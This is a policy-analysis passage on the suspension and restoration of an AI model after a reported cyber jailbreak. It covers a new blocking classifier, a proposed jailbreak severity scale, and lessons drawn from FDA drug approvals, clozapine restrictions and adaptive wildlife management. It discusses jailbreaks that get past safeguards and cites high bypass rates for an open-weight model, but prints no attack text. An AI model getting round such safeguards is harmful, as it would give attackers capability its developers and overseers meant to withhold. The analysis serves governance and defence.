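Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase, so outsiders can't weigh it against the classifier's benefit.

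A classifier can easily block a known technique that engineers have just trained it on. Attackers reword requests, so it matters more how often the classifier stops variants written by people who haven't seen the training data. That rate would show whether Anthropic had fixed a type of weakness or only one example of it.

The new classifier is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own findings. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic was right about marginal uplift, the classifier prevented almost no harm and left programmers with more false alarms. If the technique could have found harder flaws, the classifier was worth having, but the company's original assessment was too reassuring. In September, Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code,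 which suggests that it never thought this part of the behaviour very dangerous.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But this account is second-hand and includes no numbers, and if the praise also applies to the old safeguards, it doesn't show what had to change before Fable 5 could return. Running the same test in the second week of June might have avoided much of the suspension.

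### A scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

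Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. Adding makes sense if the scores are logarithmic, like the Richter scale, so that each extra point multiplies the risk. The exception is capability gain, which means the same as marginal uplift. If it is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is.

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if | The Amazon finding |
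|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack | Above zero, since it found several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Unclear, as Anthropic gives no number of attempts |
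| Discoverability | It takes specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public | Unclear, as others might have found it independently |

By Anthropic's own assessment, the finding that led to Fable 5's withdrawal for all users would rate CJS-0. If capability gain scored even one point, the other three axes would count and the rating could be higher. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on a comparison that Anthropic ran itself. Anthropic also proposed the scale afterwards, when it had an interest in a rule that gave its own case the lowest rating. The rule is still sensible, but someone other than the developer should score capability gain.

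The total sets the minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, when a narrow technique has produced a critical new flaw in widely used software, or when no quick fix exists. This answers part of the objection about narrow jailbreaks, but it doesn't help when assessors wrongly score capability gain as zero because they tried the technique only on easy examples.

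A jailbreak's severity also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

What attackers can do without Fable 5 can change quickly. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe an open-weight Chinese model that can build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but CAISI had also assessed the model's cyber capabilities that month. Once attackers can download such a model, many jailbreaks of Fable 5 add less to what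 they can already do, so the CJS ratings of those jailbreaks should fall even if Fable 5 hasn't changed. The lower ratings would correctly measure marginal harm, but if the whole industry used this rule, one developer's careless release would lower the standard for all the others.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal for scoring jailbreaks with security professionals' two decades of experience using three systems for ranking software flaws. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC leads an organisation through questions to a decision, such as whether to patch immediately. A severe flaw that nobody exploits can often wait, so a severity score alone is a poor guide to priorities. Anthropic's proposal has the same limitation. The company promises immediate mitigation for the most severe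 jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, but assigns no particular response to lower levels.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria are close to the first three of Anthropic's axes, so the industry seems to be converging on what to measure. In August the US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A test of capability alone would not have settled the June dispute, because both sides already knew that the underlying model was dangerous and disagreed about how much of that capability the bypass released.

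### What the reversal lacked

Neither Anthropic nor the government had said in advance what would trigger a reversal. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find jailbreaks, but hadn't said which kind would make it withdraw the model. The government didn't give a threshold in its letter either. This also made the government's motives harder to judge. Bove notes that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. With a published trigger, officials could have shown that they were treating Anthropic as they would any other company.

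The response was also all or nothing. Requests that Fable 5 blocked already went to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have widened the safety margin for two weeks and sent nearly all security work to the weaker model. People using Fable 5 to write essays or analyse sales figures would have noticed little difference.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that full suspension costs users $20 million a day, or $360 million over 18 days, and that a serious bypass left open for that time would cause $10 billion in damage. Suppose the wider margin would prevent 80% of that damage at a twentieth of the cost, or $18 million. The wider margin is then worthwhile if the chance that the bypass is serious exceeds about 0.2%. Full suspension would prevent another $2 billion of damage for an extra $342 million, which is worthwhile only if the chance is above 17%. An official who thought the chance was 5% should have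 chosen the wider margin. Full suspension would look better if the bypass could also defeat the wider margin, which engineers could have tested within days.

The conditions for return were no clearer than the grounds for withdrawal. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a favourable opinion from CAISI and several promises. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to new models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks, dedicate staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. These promises may well help with the next incident, but they are not evidence that Anthropic had fixed this one. A published test could have set a maximum success rate for the reported technique and new variants of it, set a maximum rise in false positives, and specified who would measure both.

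Finally, defenders had no guaranteed access. For two weeks no Glasswing member could use Mythos 5, although Anthropic's other models stayed available, presumably including the older Mythos Preview. The loss was probably small, because members had used Mythos 5 for only three days and few could have come to depend on it. It would be much larger if a government suspended a model that hospitals and power companies had relied on for a year. Officials could limit that loss by agreeing beforehand on a list of organisations that keep access during a suspension. The 26 June approval did roughly this for US organisations, but only after two weeks, and defenders abroad still had no access to a model that protects software used everywhere.

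## Provisional drug approvals and the lifting of drug restrictions

When the US government suspended Fable 5, nobody had written down what would justify suspending the model or restoring access to it. Drug regulators have worked with such written conditions for more than thirty years. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug on early evidence, provided the company then tests whether the drug actually helps patients. In 2025 the FDA lifted a safety restriction on clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, partly because the restriction was keeping people from treatment.

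### How accelerated approval works

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying before trials of new drugs could finish. It covers only drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) sets out the legal test. The company must usually show that the drug affects a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", meaning that patients live longer, feel better or function better. The FDA also considers whether other treatments exist. Approval is harder to justify if the drug adds little to them, much as relaxing an AI misuse restriction is harder to justify if defenders already have good tools.

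Most of these drugs treat cancer, and the usual surrogate is tumour shrinkage. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, explain that a surrogate has to predict how the outcome will change after treatment, not just correlate with it. Fever often accompanies a dangerous infection, but a drug that lowers the fever may leave the infection untouched. Similarly, companies that find many flaws in their software may suffer fewer break-ins because they have good security teams, so a tool that helps a company find more flaws might not reduce break-ins.

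After approval, the company has to complete a confirmatory study, usually a randomised trial, to test whether the expected benefit is real. If the study succeeds, the FDA converts the drug to regular approval. If it fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval, but the company can ask for a hearing first. In the meantime the drug stays on sale. As *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* notes, US drugs on this route formally count as fully approved from the start.

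The European Union reverses that default with its conditional marketing authorisation, which dates from 2006 and expires after one year unless renewed. To renew it, the company must report on the studies it has promised to complete (its "specific obligations"), and regulators reassess the drug's benefits and risks. Once the company has met these obligations, it can get a standard authorisation. Regulators grant a conditional authorisation only if the company will probably be able to supply the missing data, and if the benefit of having the drug now outweighs the risk of approving it before those data arrive.

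An expiry date forces regulators to decide whether to renew an approval, but it doesn't guarantee that a drug with unconfirmed benefits will lose its approval quickly. The EU conditionally authorised Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2014. Later trials failed to confirm its benefit, and the EU's expert committee recommended against renewal in September 2023, but the European Commission didn't refuse renewal until March 2025.

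Blenrep, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, allows a more direct comparison because it had provisional approval in both the United States and Europe when a confirmatory study failed in November 2022. Its manufacturer, GSK, began withdrawing it in the United States that month at the FDA's request. In Europe, GSK contested the committee's advice, and the authorisation lasted until February 2024. For this drug, the company's willingness to cooperate mattered more than the expiry date.

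### How often the benefit proved real

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff published the best-known estimate for cancer drugs in JAMA in 2024. They examined 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one use, and followed them for more than five years. OncLive's *In 5 Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* reports that 43% showed a clinical benefit in confirmatory studies. Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024) reports that another 19 approvals (41%) did not improve survival or quality of life, and that seven (15%) had no results yet.

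Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024) reports that the FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 approvals (63%) to regular approval. Only 20 of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit, so at least nine were converted without that evidence. In a wider group that included later approvals, 29 of 48 conversions relied on surrogate measures. A confirmatory study that measures a second surrogate leaves much of the original doubt unresolved. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it treated a count of verified flaws as confirmation of a count of suspected ones.

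Some of the drugs without a proven benefit may still work. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that many cancer trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which shrinks any difference in survival. Other trials were too small to show a benefit. But most of the uncertainty that accelerated approval was supposed to settle within a few years remained after five.

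The benefits were also very unevenly distributed. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who received drugs for 90 uses under accelerated approval. About 17% took drugs for uses that later lost approval, and 45% took drugs that extended survival. Early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of about $263,000 each. Three of the 90 uses accounted for 68% of those years.

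A provisional scheme can therefore be worthwhile even if most approvals disappoint, because a few large successes outweigh the failures. Relaxing AI restrictions for defenders may follow the same pattern, with a few browser and operating-system teams producing most of the protection. If so, a developer could keep most of ΔB, the added defensive benefit, while approving far fewer accounts.

### Why confirmatory studies run late

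Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that in 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory studies, 35 had studies that were past their original completion dates. A company already selling its drug has less reason to hurry a study whose result could end those sales. Patients who can get the drug by prescription also have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

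Drugs move from provisional to full approval sooner when their confirmatory studies start before the provisional approval. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) looked at 102 provisional cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. The median wait was 2.8 years if the study was already running at provisional approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't. The early start may not explain the whole difference, since a company with a promising drug has more reason both to start early and to finish quickly.

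Delay can also suggest a weaker result. In the same group, drugs that improved survival in the confirmatory study converted to full approval after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. Tibau and colleagues conclude that patients and doctors should treat a late study as a warning. It would be reasonable to treat a developer's overdue evaluation of a relaxed restriction the same way.

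It is harder to say whether the process has become faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to conversion for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. But Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that it rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). The two analyses cover different drugs, and averages for recent approvals can mislead because they leave out unfinished cases. A drug given accelerated approval in 2022 can enter a 2024 average only if it converted within two years.

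### Makena

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In the original trial of 463 women, 36% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The FDA gave Makena accelerated approval in 2011 because it judged that fewer early births were reasonably likely to mean healthier babies, and it required a confirmatory study.

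In that study of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, 11.0% of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, almost the same as the 11.5% on placebo. Serious complications in newborns were about as common in both groups. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, according to the FDA's announcement of its final decision. The withdrawal took effect in April 2023, twelve years after approval and about four years after the negative result. Fortune (2023) called it the first time the FDA had formally forced such a drug off the market, since earlier manufacturers had withdrawn their drugs themselves once the agency made its intentions clear.

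The manufacturer had some grounds to argue that the drug might work only for women at high risk. Most of the women in the second study lived outside the United States, largely in Russia and Ukraine, and their risk of an early birth was much lower than in the original trial. But the approval itself had helped to cause this problem, because American women who could get Makena from their doctors had little reason to join a study in which they might receive a placebo. Enrolment had begun in 2009, before approval, but that was not early enough. The company would have had to enrol most of its American participants before the drug went on sale.

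Makena therefore got the benefit of the doubt throughout the dispute, even though it had known side effects, including blood clots and depression. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count three contested withdrawals. Makena's took 30 months from proposal to withdrawal, compared with 11 months for the cancer drug Avastin as a treatment for breast cancer and seven for Pepaxto, a myeloma drug.

Avastin also shows how a drug can do well on a surrogate measure without benefiting patients. In breast cancer, it initially seemed to delay tumour growth, but it did not help patients live longer, partly because the treatment itself killed some of them. Tumour growth measured only the drug's effect on the cancer. Similarly, a count of patched flaws leaves out any attacks that relaxing the model's restrictions made possible.

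### The 2022 reform and later changes

By 2022, some drugs had been approved on early evidence too weak to make approval a reasonable bet. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy because it raised levels of dystrophin, a muscle protein that patients lack. Key FDA staff thought dystrophin would have to reach at least 10% of its normal level to predict a benefit, but in trials the drug achieved less than 1%. Approval based on a surrogate measure such as dystrophin should therefore require a minimum improvement, rather than any improvement at all.

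In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee voted against regular approval for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because the evidence that it helped patients was too weak. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared plaque from the brain. A surrogate measure such as plaque is useful while the real outcome is unknown, but it is a poor substitute for trials that have already measured that outcome with disappointing results. An AI developer would be making the same substitution if it ran a trial of relaxed access, saw no increase in flaws repaired, and justified the relaxation by the number of flaws found.

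Congress reformed the system in December 2022. The FDA could already withdraw a drug if its maker neglected the confirmatory study, a power that FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) traces to the original regulations. The new law let the agency act earlier:

- It can require the confirmatory study to be under way before approval. The FDA had already asked this of some companies, as AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* notes, but now it had explicit authority.
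- It can set conditions for the study's progress, such as enrolment targets and a completion date.
- Companies must report progress about every 180 days, where they used to report once a year.
- It can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the study fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently.

In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA said it would generally count a study as under way only if participants had begun to enrol, the completion date was realistic, and the company's progress and plans gave good reason to expect it to finish on time. If recruitment is likely to be especially hard after approval, as it was for Makena, the agency may require full enrolment before approval. It may waive the requirement that a study be under way if the study depends on a future event, such as an outbreak that hasn't happened yet.

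The FDA has become more willing to act on bad results. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of cancer uses between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since. The new law can't account for all of the increase, because the agency had begun reviewing old approvals before Congress passed it.

Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how much still depends on the people applying the rules. The FDA approved it provisionally in 2023. In the confirmatory study, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and untreated boys by 1.9, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. According to *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (Anbil, 2026), the agency still converted the drug to regular approval in June 2024 and opened it to older boys and those who could no longer walk, over the objections of three review teams.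 Two patients who could not walk then died of liver failure. In November 2025 the FDA restricted the drug to patients who can walk and added its strongest warning.

There was a case for flexibility, since some secondary measures improved and many parents valued them. But the company and the agency had named a main outcome beforehand to prevent anyone from choosing a more favorable one afterwards. The emergency response was also disorderly. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe how the FDA abruptly demanded a halt to shipments, outside its usual withdrawal procedure, and partly reversed itself after families protested.

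The FDA still regularly grants provisional approvals. Its *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* lists 12 new ones by early December 2025, eight of them for cancer. BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh’s biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said it would compare the surrogates used in past approvals with what eventually happened to patients. AI developers could test flaw counts in the same way, by checking whether the organisations that fixed the most flaws later had fewer break-ins than similar ones.

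The FDA's guidance on accelerated approval was still in draft in May 2026, Anbil writes. The following month, the agency issued a separate draft on the evidence needed for drug approvals in general. Under that draft, the normal requirement would be one strong trial with supporting evidence, where the FDA used to expect two trials, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The FDA would also prefer clinical outcomes to surrogates where feasible, which could make accelerated approval less common. The agency's new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs, described in Jensen's *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (2026), may lead to more changes.

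The June draft adds that how strong the evidence from a single trial must be depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. Take a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 2.5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. If half of the drugs tested this way work, about 3% of the positive results will be false, but if only a tenth work, about 22% will be. For the same reason, a developer that tries many relaxations and publishes the one with a good result needs a stricter threshold.

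Companies can also avoid the provisional route. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study which found that most FDA approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate measures. Requiring a confirmatory study does little good if companies can get permanent approval on similar evidence. A rule for relaxing AI restrictions would have the same loophole if a developer could describe a relaxation as a fix for false positives.

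### Lifting the clozapine restriction

Clozapine is generally considered the most effective drug for schizophrenia, according to The Medical Letter (2025). It can work when other drugs have failed, and it reduces the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics. But it can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. After a cluster of deaths in Finland in 1975, the manufacturer withdrew the drug in several countries.

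The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 on the condition that patients had weekly blood tests for as long as treatment lasted. From 1998 it allowed fortnightly tests after six months, and from 2005 it allowed monthly tests after a year, though patients still needed 39 tests in the first year. Doctors had to report the results to a registry, and pharmacists could not dispense the drug without them. In 2015 the FDA replaced the manufacturers' separate registries with one shared programme.

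Early data suggested that the system saved lives. Honigfeld, who worked for the manufacturer, reported in 1996 that 382 of about 99,500 registered American patients had developed the condition and 12 had died. Honigfeld estimated that at pre-registry rates, about 995 would have developed it and 149 would have died. The comparison with older data is rough, but it implies that the tests and the registry together prevented up to 1.4 deaths per 1,000 patients.

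The harm from the rules was harder to count because it fell on people who never received the drug. Stroup and colleagues (2014) found that clozapine made up only 5.5% of new antipsychotic treatment among American Medicaid patients whose illness had not responded to other drugs. The registry can't explain all of this low use, since clozapine has other serious side effects and many patients dislike frequent blood tests.

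Other evidence related more directly to the rules. Until 2015 they set the same minimum cell count for everyone, although many people of African or Middle Eastern descent naturally have lower counts without being more prone to infection. The rules therefore kept some of these patients, the registry's false positives, from a drug they could have taken safely. In November 2021 a new version of the registry worked so badly that within a week the FDA told pharmacists they could dispense clozapine without the registry's authorisation. Patients who stop the drug suddenly can relapse into psychosis.

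The agency then re-examined the whole programme, asking whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how often they actually tested their patients. The studies covered 20 years of data and included work with the Department of Veterans Affairs and through the Sentinel system (FDA, 2025). The risk was greatest in the first months of treatment and never fell to zero, but doctors appeared to understand it much more widely than before.

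At a joint meeting in November 2024, two FDA advisory committees voted 14 to 1 that reporting blood counts to the registry was no longer necessary for safe use. They also heard from carers and from patients whom the programme had kept from treatment. The FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part on 24 February 2025 (*Information on Clozapine*, 2025) and formally removed the programme on 13 June. Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) attributed the programme's end to a long campaign.

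The FDA removed the registry, but it still recommends blood tests on the same schedule, and the drug still carries a prominent warning about neutropenia. So the agency gave up only the benefit that the registry added to tests that doctors would order anyway.

Suppose, using an invented number, that the rules keep 200 people from starting clozapine for every 1,000 patients who take it. If the tests and registry together save 1.4 lives per 1,000 patients, the rules do more harm than good only if clozapine would save more than one in 145 of the people kept off it. But if doctors would test 90% of patients without a registry, the registry itself saves only about 0.14 lives per 1,000 patients, and the threshold for the registry falls to one in 1,450.

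The case against removal rests on the other 10%. One committee member voted to keep the reporting requirement. ASCP, a society of specialists in psychiatric drugs, welcomed the freedom to decide what suits each patient, but noted that pharmacies can now dispense clozapine without knowing the blood count. If a doctor forgets a test, the pharmacist may no longer catch it. The FDA's evidence that doctors were careful also came from a period when the registry reminded them to test. Easier prescribing will bring in doctors with less experience of the drug, and without the registry the agency will find it harder to notice a decline in testing.

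### Using these lessons for AI safeguards

If a developer gives every qualified defender access on the same day, it loses its comparison group, as Makena's manufacturer largely did in the United States. For the trial of relaxed access described earlier, the developer should recruit the organisations, assign them to groups and record how many flaws they normally fix before it opens access to anyone else. Recruiting 120 security teams from a queue of applicants might take a few weeks, whereas fully enrolling a drug trial before approval can delay the drug for years.

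The study would have to be much quicker than a drug trial. Makena was the same substance in 2019 as in 2011, but OpenAI released four cybersecurity models in 2026 alone. A result after 2.8 years would describe a model that hardly anyone still used. A better study would compare two access policies, let both groups move to new models as they appear, and report after six months.

Biodefence may need something like the FDA's exception for outbreaks, because nobody can test whether a tool speeds up the response to an epidemic until an epidemic occurs. A developer could agree on the study's design and participants in advance, so that the study starts when the outbreak does. Meanwhile, it could require evidence that doesn't depend on an outbreak, such as results from the test with disguised DNA orders described earlier.

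Approval should also have an end date by default, as provisional drug approvals do in Europe but not in the United States. Makena stayed on the market for four years after a study failed to find a benefit. If 10,000 approved accounts kept their access for four years after a similar result, that would add 40,000 account-years. At one serious misuse per 1,000 account-years, the delay would lead to 40 serious misuses. Defenders who have built the model into their work need some notice before access ends, and an end date known from the start provides it.

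The clozapine decision is a good model for counting the harm a restriction does, because the FDA counted lost access as a harm even though the people affected didn't appear in the registry. The FDA also separated the protective step, the blood test, from the paperwork around it. A developer could similarly drop an application form that keeps out small security teams while still monitoring what they do with the model. But it should keep the data it would need to discover a mistake, because removing both the form and the monitoring would leave it worse informed than the FDA is now.

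These comparisons have limits, most importantly that drugs have no adversary. The FDA could use 20 years of clozapine data because the drug's effect on white blood cells doesn't change when the FDA changes its rules. Attackers read developers' announcements, and relaxing a restriction may attract people who had previously gone elsewhere. A misuse rate measured before the change can therefore be wrong the day after it, and even a successful confirmatory study will go out of date.

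Patients also bear most of a drug's risks themselves. Someone with severe schizophrenia can decide that relief is worth a small chance of a fatal infection, and the FDA can reasonably give weight to that choice. When a developer relaxes a safeguard, defenders receive much of the benefit, but some of the harm falls on hospitals and households that never agreed to the change. Testimony from defenders who benefit is good evidence of ΔB, but it can't show that the people exposed to ΔH, the added harm, would accept that risk. A bad drug also harms only the people who take it, or sometimes their children, whereas one misuse of an AI model could harm millions.

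The FDA doesn't sell the drugs it approves, and the decision on Makena was the agency's to make, though the manufacturer could delay it. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, judge the evidence for relaxing their own restrictions and earn money from the accounts they approve. The US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, but that review covers who gets access, not whether the looser safeguards are doing any good. Elevidys showed that even an independent body may set aside a failed study, and a company reviewing its own product has even more reason to look for a secondary measure that improved.

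## Adaptive management and triggers set in advance

A confirmatory study produces one result, but a developer has to keep deciding who gets access as models and attackers change. People who manage fisheries, forests and wild game have a similar problem. They set rules for systems they only partly understand, and they would never act if they waited for certainty. Many use adaptive management, which means acting now, treating the action as a test between rival explanations, monitoring the result and revising the rules based on what they learn.

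### Acting in order to learn

The ecologists C.S. Holling and Carl Walters developed adaptive management in the 1970s, partly out of frustration with attempts to predict a policy's effects from models alone. The founding text is *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, 1978). *Adaptive Environmental Management*, from IIASA, the research institute that co-sponsored the book, summarizes the book's advice as taking uncertainty into account instead of eliminating it. Rist's *Adaptive management* traces the usual definition, management that deliberately increases knowledge and reduces uncertainty, to Holling and to a 1986 book by Walters.

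*Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) divides adaptive management into six steps. Managers agree on goals with the people affected, list several options (which can include doing nothing), and build models or an experiment that can distinguish between the options. Then they act, monitor and adjust. The third step separates adaptive management from trial and error, in which a manager changes something whenever things go wrong and may never learn why.

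In passive adaptive management, managers choose whatever looks best on current evidence and learn from the results, while in the active form they also choose some actions partly for the information. For example, a developer manages passively if it opens access to every qualified defender and watches the results, and actively if it admits a random half first, delaying access for the other half to get a comparison. Westgate and colleagues don't think the active form is always better, because it can be controversial when an experiment harms part of the system and is pointless when more knowledge would hardly improve the decision.

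### How the United States sets duck-hunting rules

The best-known working example, begun in 1995, sets hunting rules for mallard ducks. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* describes a yearly cycle. The Service starts with a short list of possible rules, which differ in season length and daily limit per hunter. It also has several population models, each weighted by the probability that it is the right one. It picks the rules that best serve a stated objective given the current weights, and records how many ducks each model predicts for the following spring. After the spring count, it raises the weights of the models that predicted well and lowers the rest.

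Four models of mallards in the middle of the continent combined competing answers to two questions. The first was whether hunting deaths are additive, meaning they come on top of natural deaths, or compensatory, meaning fewer ducks die of other causes when hunters take some, so hunting does less damage. The second was how sharply breeding slows as the population grows.

Bayes' rule gives the size of each change in weight. With two models,

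new weight of model 1 = w₁L₁ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂)

where w is a model's old weight and L is its likelihood, or how probable the actual count was if that model is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models start at 50%. The additive model predicts 7.0 million ducks, the compensatory model predicts 8.0 million, and each prediction has a standard error of 0.8 million. The survey then finds 7.1 million. On a normal curve, the relative likelihoods are 0.99 for the additive model, which missed by 0.1 million, and 0.53 for the compensatory one, which missed by 0.9 million. The additive model's weight rises to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.53), or 65%. A second year like this would take it to 78%.

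The real weights for the two kinds of hunting death changed much more slowly, moving less in 24 years than the invented ones would have in two. According to a later report by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, the additive models together had 72% of the weight by 2019, up from 50% in 1995. But the same surveys were almost conclusive about breeding, with over 99% of the weight on the models in which breeding slows only weakly.

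The difference probably arose because hunting rules hardly varied. The Ducks Unlimited Podcast's *Waterfowl Harvest Management Series, Part 12* looks back on 25 years of liberal regulations, the most permissive option, and Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* forecasts the same for 2027–28. Duck numbers and breeding ponds varied widely from year to year, which tested the breeding models, but the effect of heavy hunting is hard to learn without years of light hunting for comparison.

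Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, compared this passive approach with an active one that would vary the rules partly to learn. They expected the passive approach to do nearly as well, given the Service's models, objectives and choice of rules. This weighs against experimenting for its own sake, but it applies poorly to AI access, where a developer can't wait 24 years and has no comparison group unless it creates one.

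The new weights still made the harvest policy more conservative than in the early years, according to *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (Johnson, 2011). A more conservative policy could still produce 25 liberal seasons because it covers every possible population size, and ducks were usually plentiful enough for the liberal option.

In 1999 all four models predicted too few ducks, perhaps because they all lacked an important factor. Bayes' rule can't reveal this, since it only divides 100% of the probability among the listed models, and one will get the largest share even if all are wrong. A manager also has to check whether that model predicts well. The Service has since replaced the four mallard models with a single one that estimates the strength of each effect, which suits a question of degree better than choosing between extremes does.

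The objective can matter as much as the evidence. In 2021 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service still gave hunting less value when it expected the population to fall below a goal of 8.5 million. Its *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) left that discount out of the objective and recommended liberal rules after a count of 6.61 million. The old objective might have led to stricter rules. An AI developer could similarly widen access without new evidence by putting a higher value on defenders' time. It should therefore publish the objective along with the rule, so that outsiders can tell which one changed.

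### Triggers

Running a programme with model weights is demanding, and many agencies use triggers instead, which are simpler. In *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, Schultz and Nie (2012) define a trigger as a commitment, negotiated in advance, to take a particular action if monitoring shows a particular result. A usable trigger needs a measured quantity, a threshold, a response and a named person who must carry it out. None of these existed when the US government suspended Fable 5 in June 2026.

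Schultz and Nie compare triggers to traffic lights. A red light marks a legal limit. A yellow light calls for more protection or a slower pace because a protected resource is being harmed, and a green light allows an agency to go further. Most proposals for AI access concentrate on red lights. Yellow lights are probably more useful, because a developer is more likely to act on a warning if the required response is small.

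They found that the hardest question was where to set the threshold. Some groups want triggers to fire early, before damage becomes irreversible, while those who profit from the activity have an interest in a later one. The mallard programme had such a dispute. In 2003, at the request of regional councils of state wildlife agencies, the Service agreed not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. Five years later it stopped counting Alaskan birds in this population, so it had to lower the threshold. Subtracting Alaska's 1985 count gave 5.25 million, but simulations suggested that this threshold would make closed seasons 70% more frequent in two of the four regions. The Service settled on 4.75 million.

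This was defensible because Alaska's mallards had become more numerous since 1985, and simulations showed that the new threshold would perform about as well as the original. But the Service reconsidered its first answer only after seeing how many closures it would cause. An AI developer that redefines "serious misuse" will face the same temptation, and it should have to show, as the Service did, that the revised trigger would fire about as often as the old one in the same circumstances.

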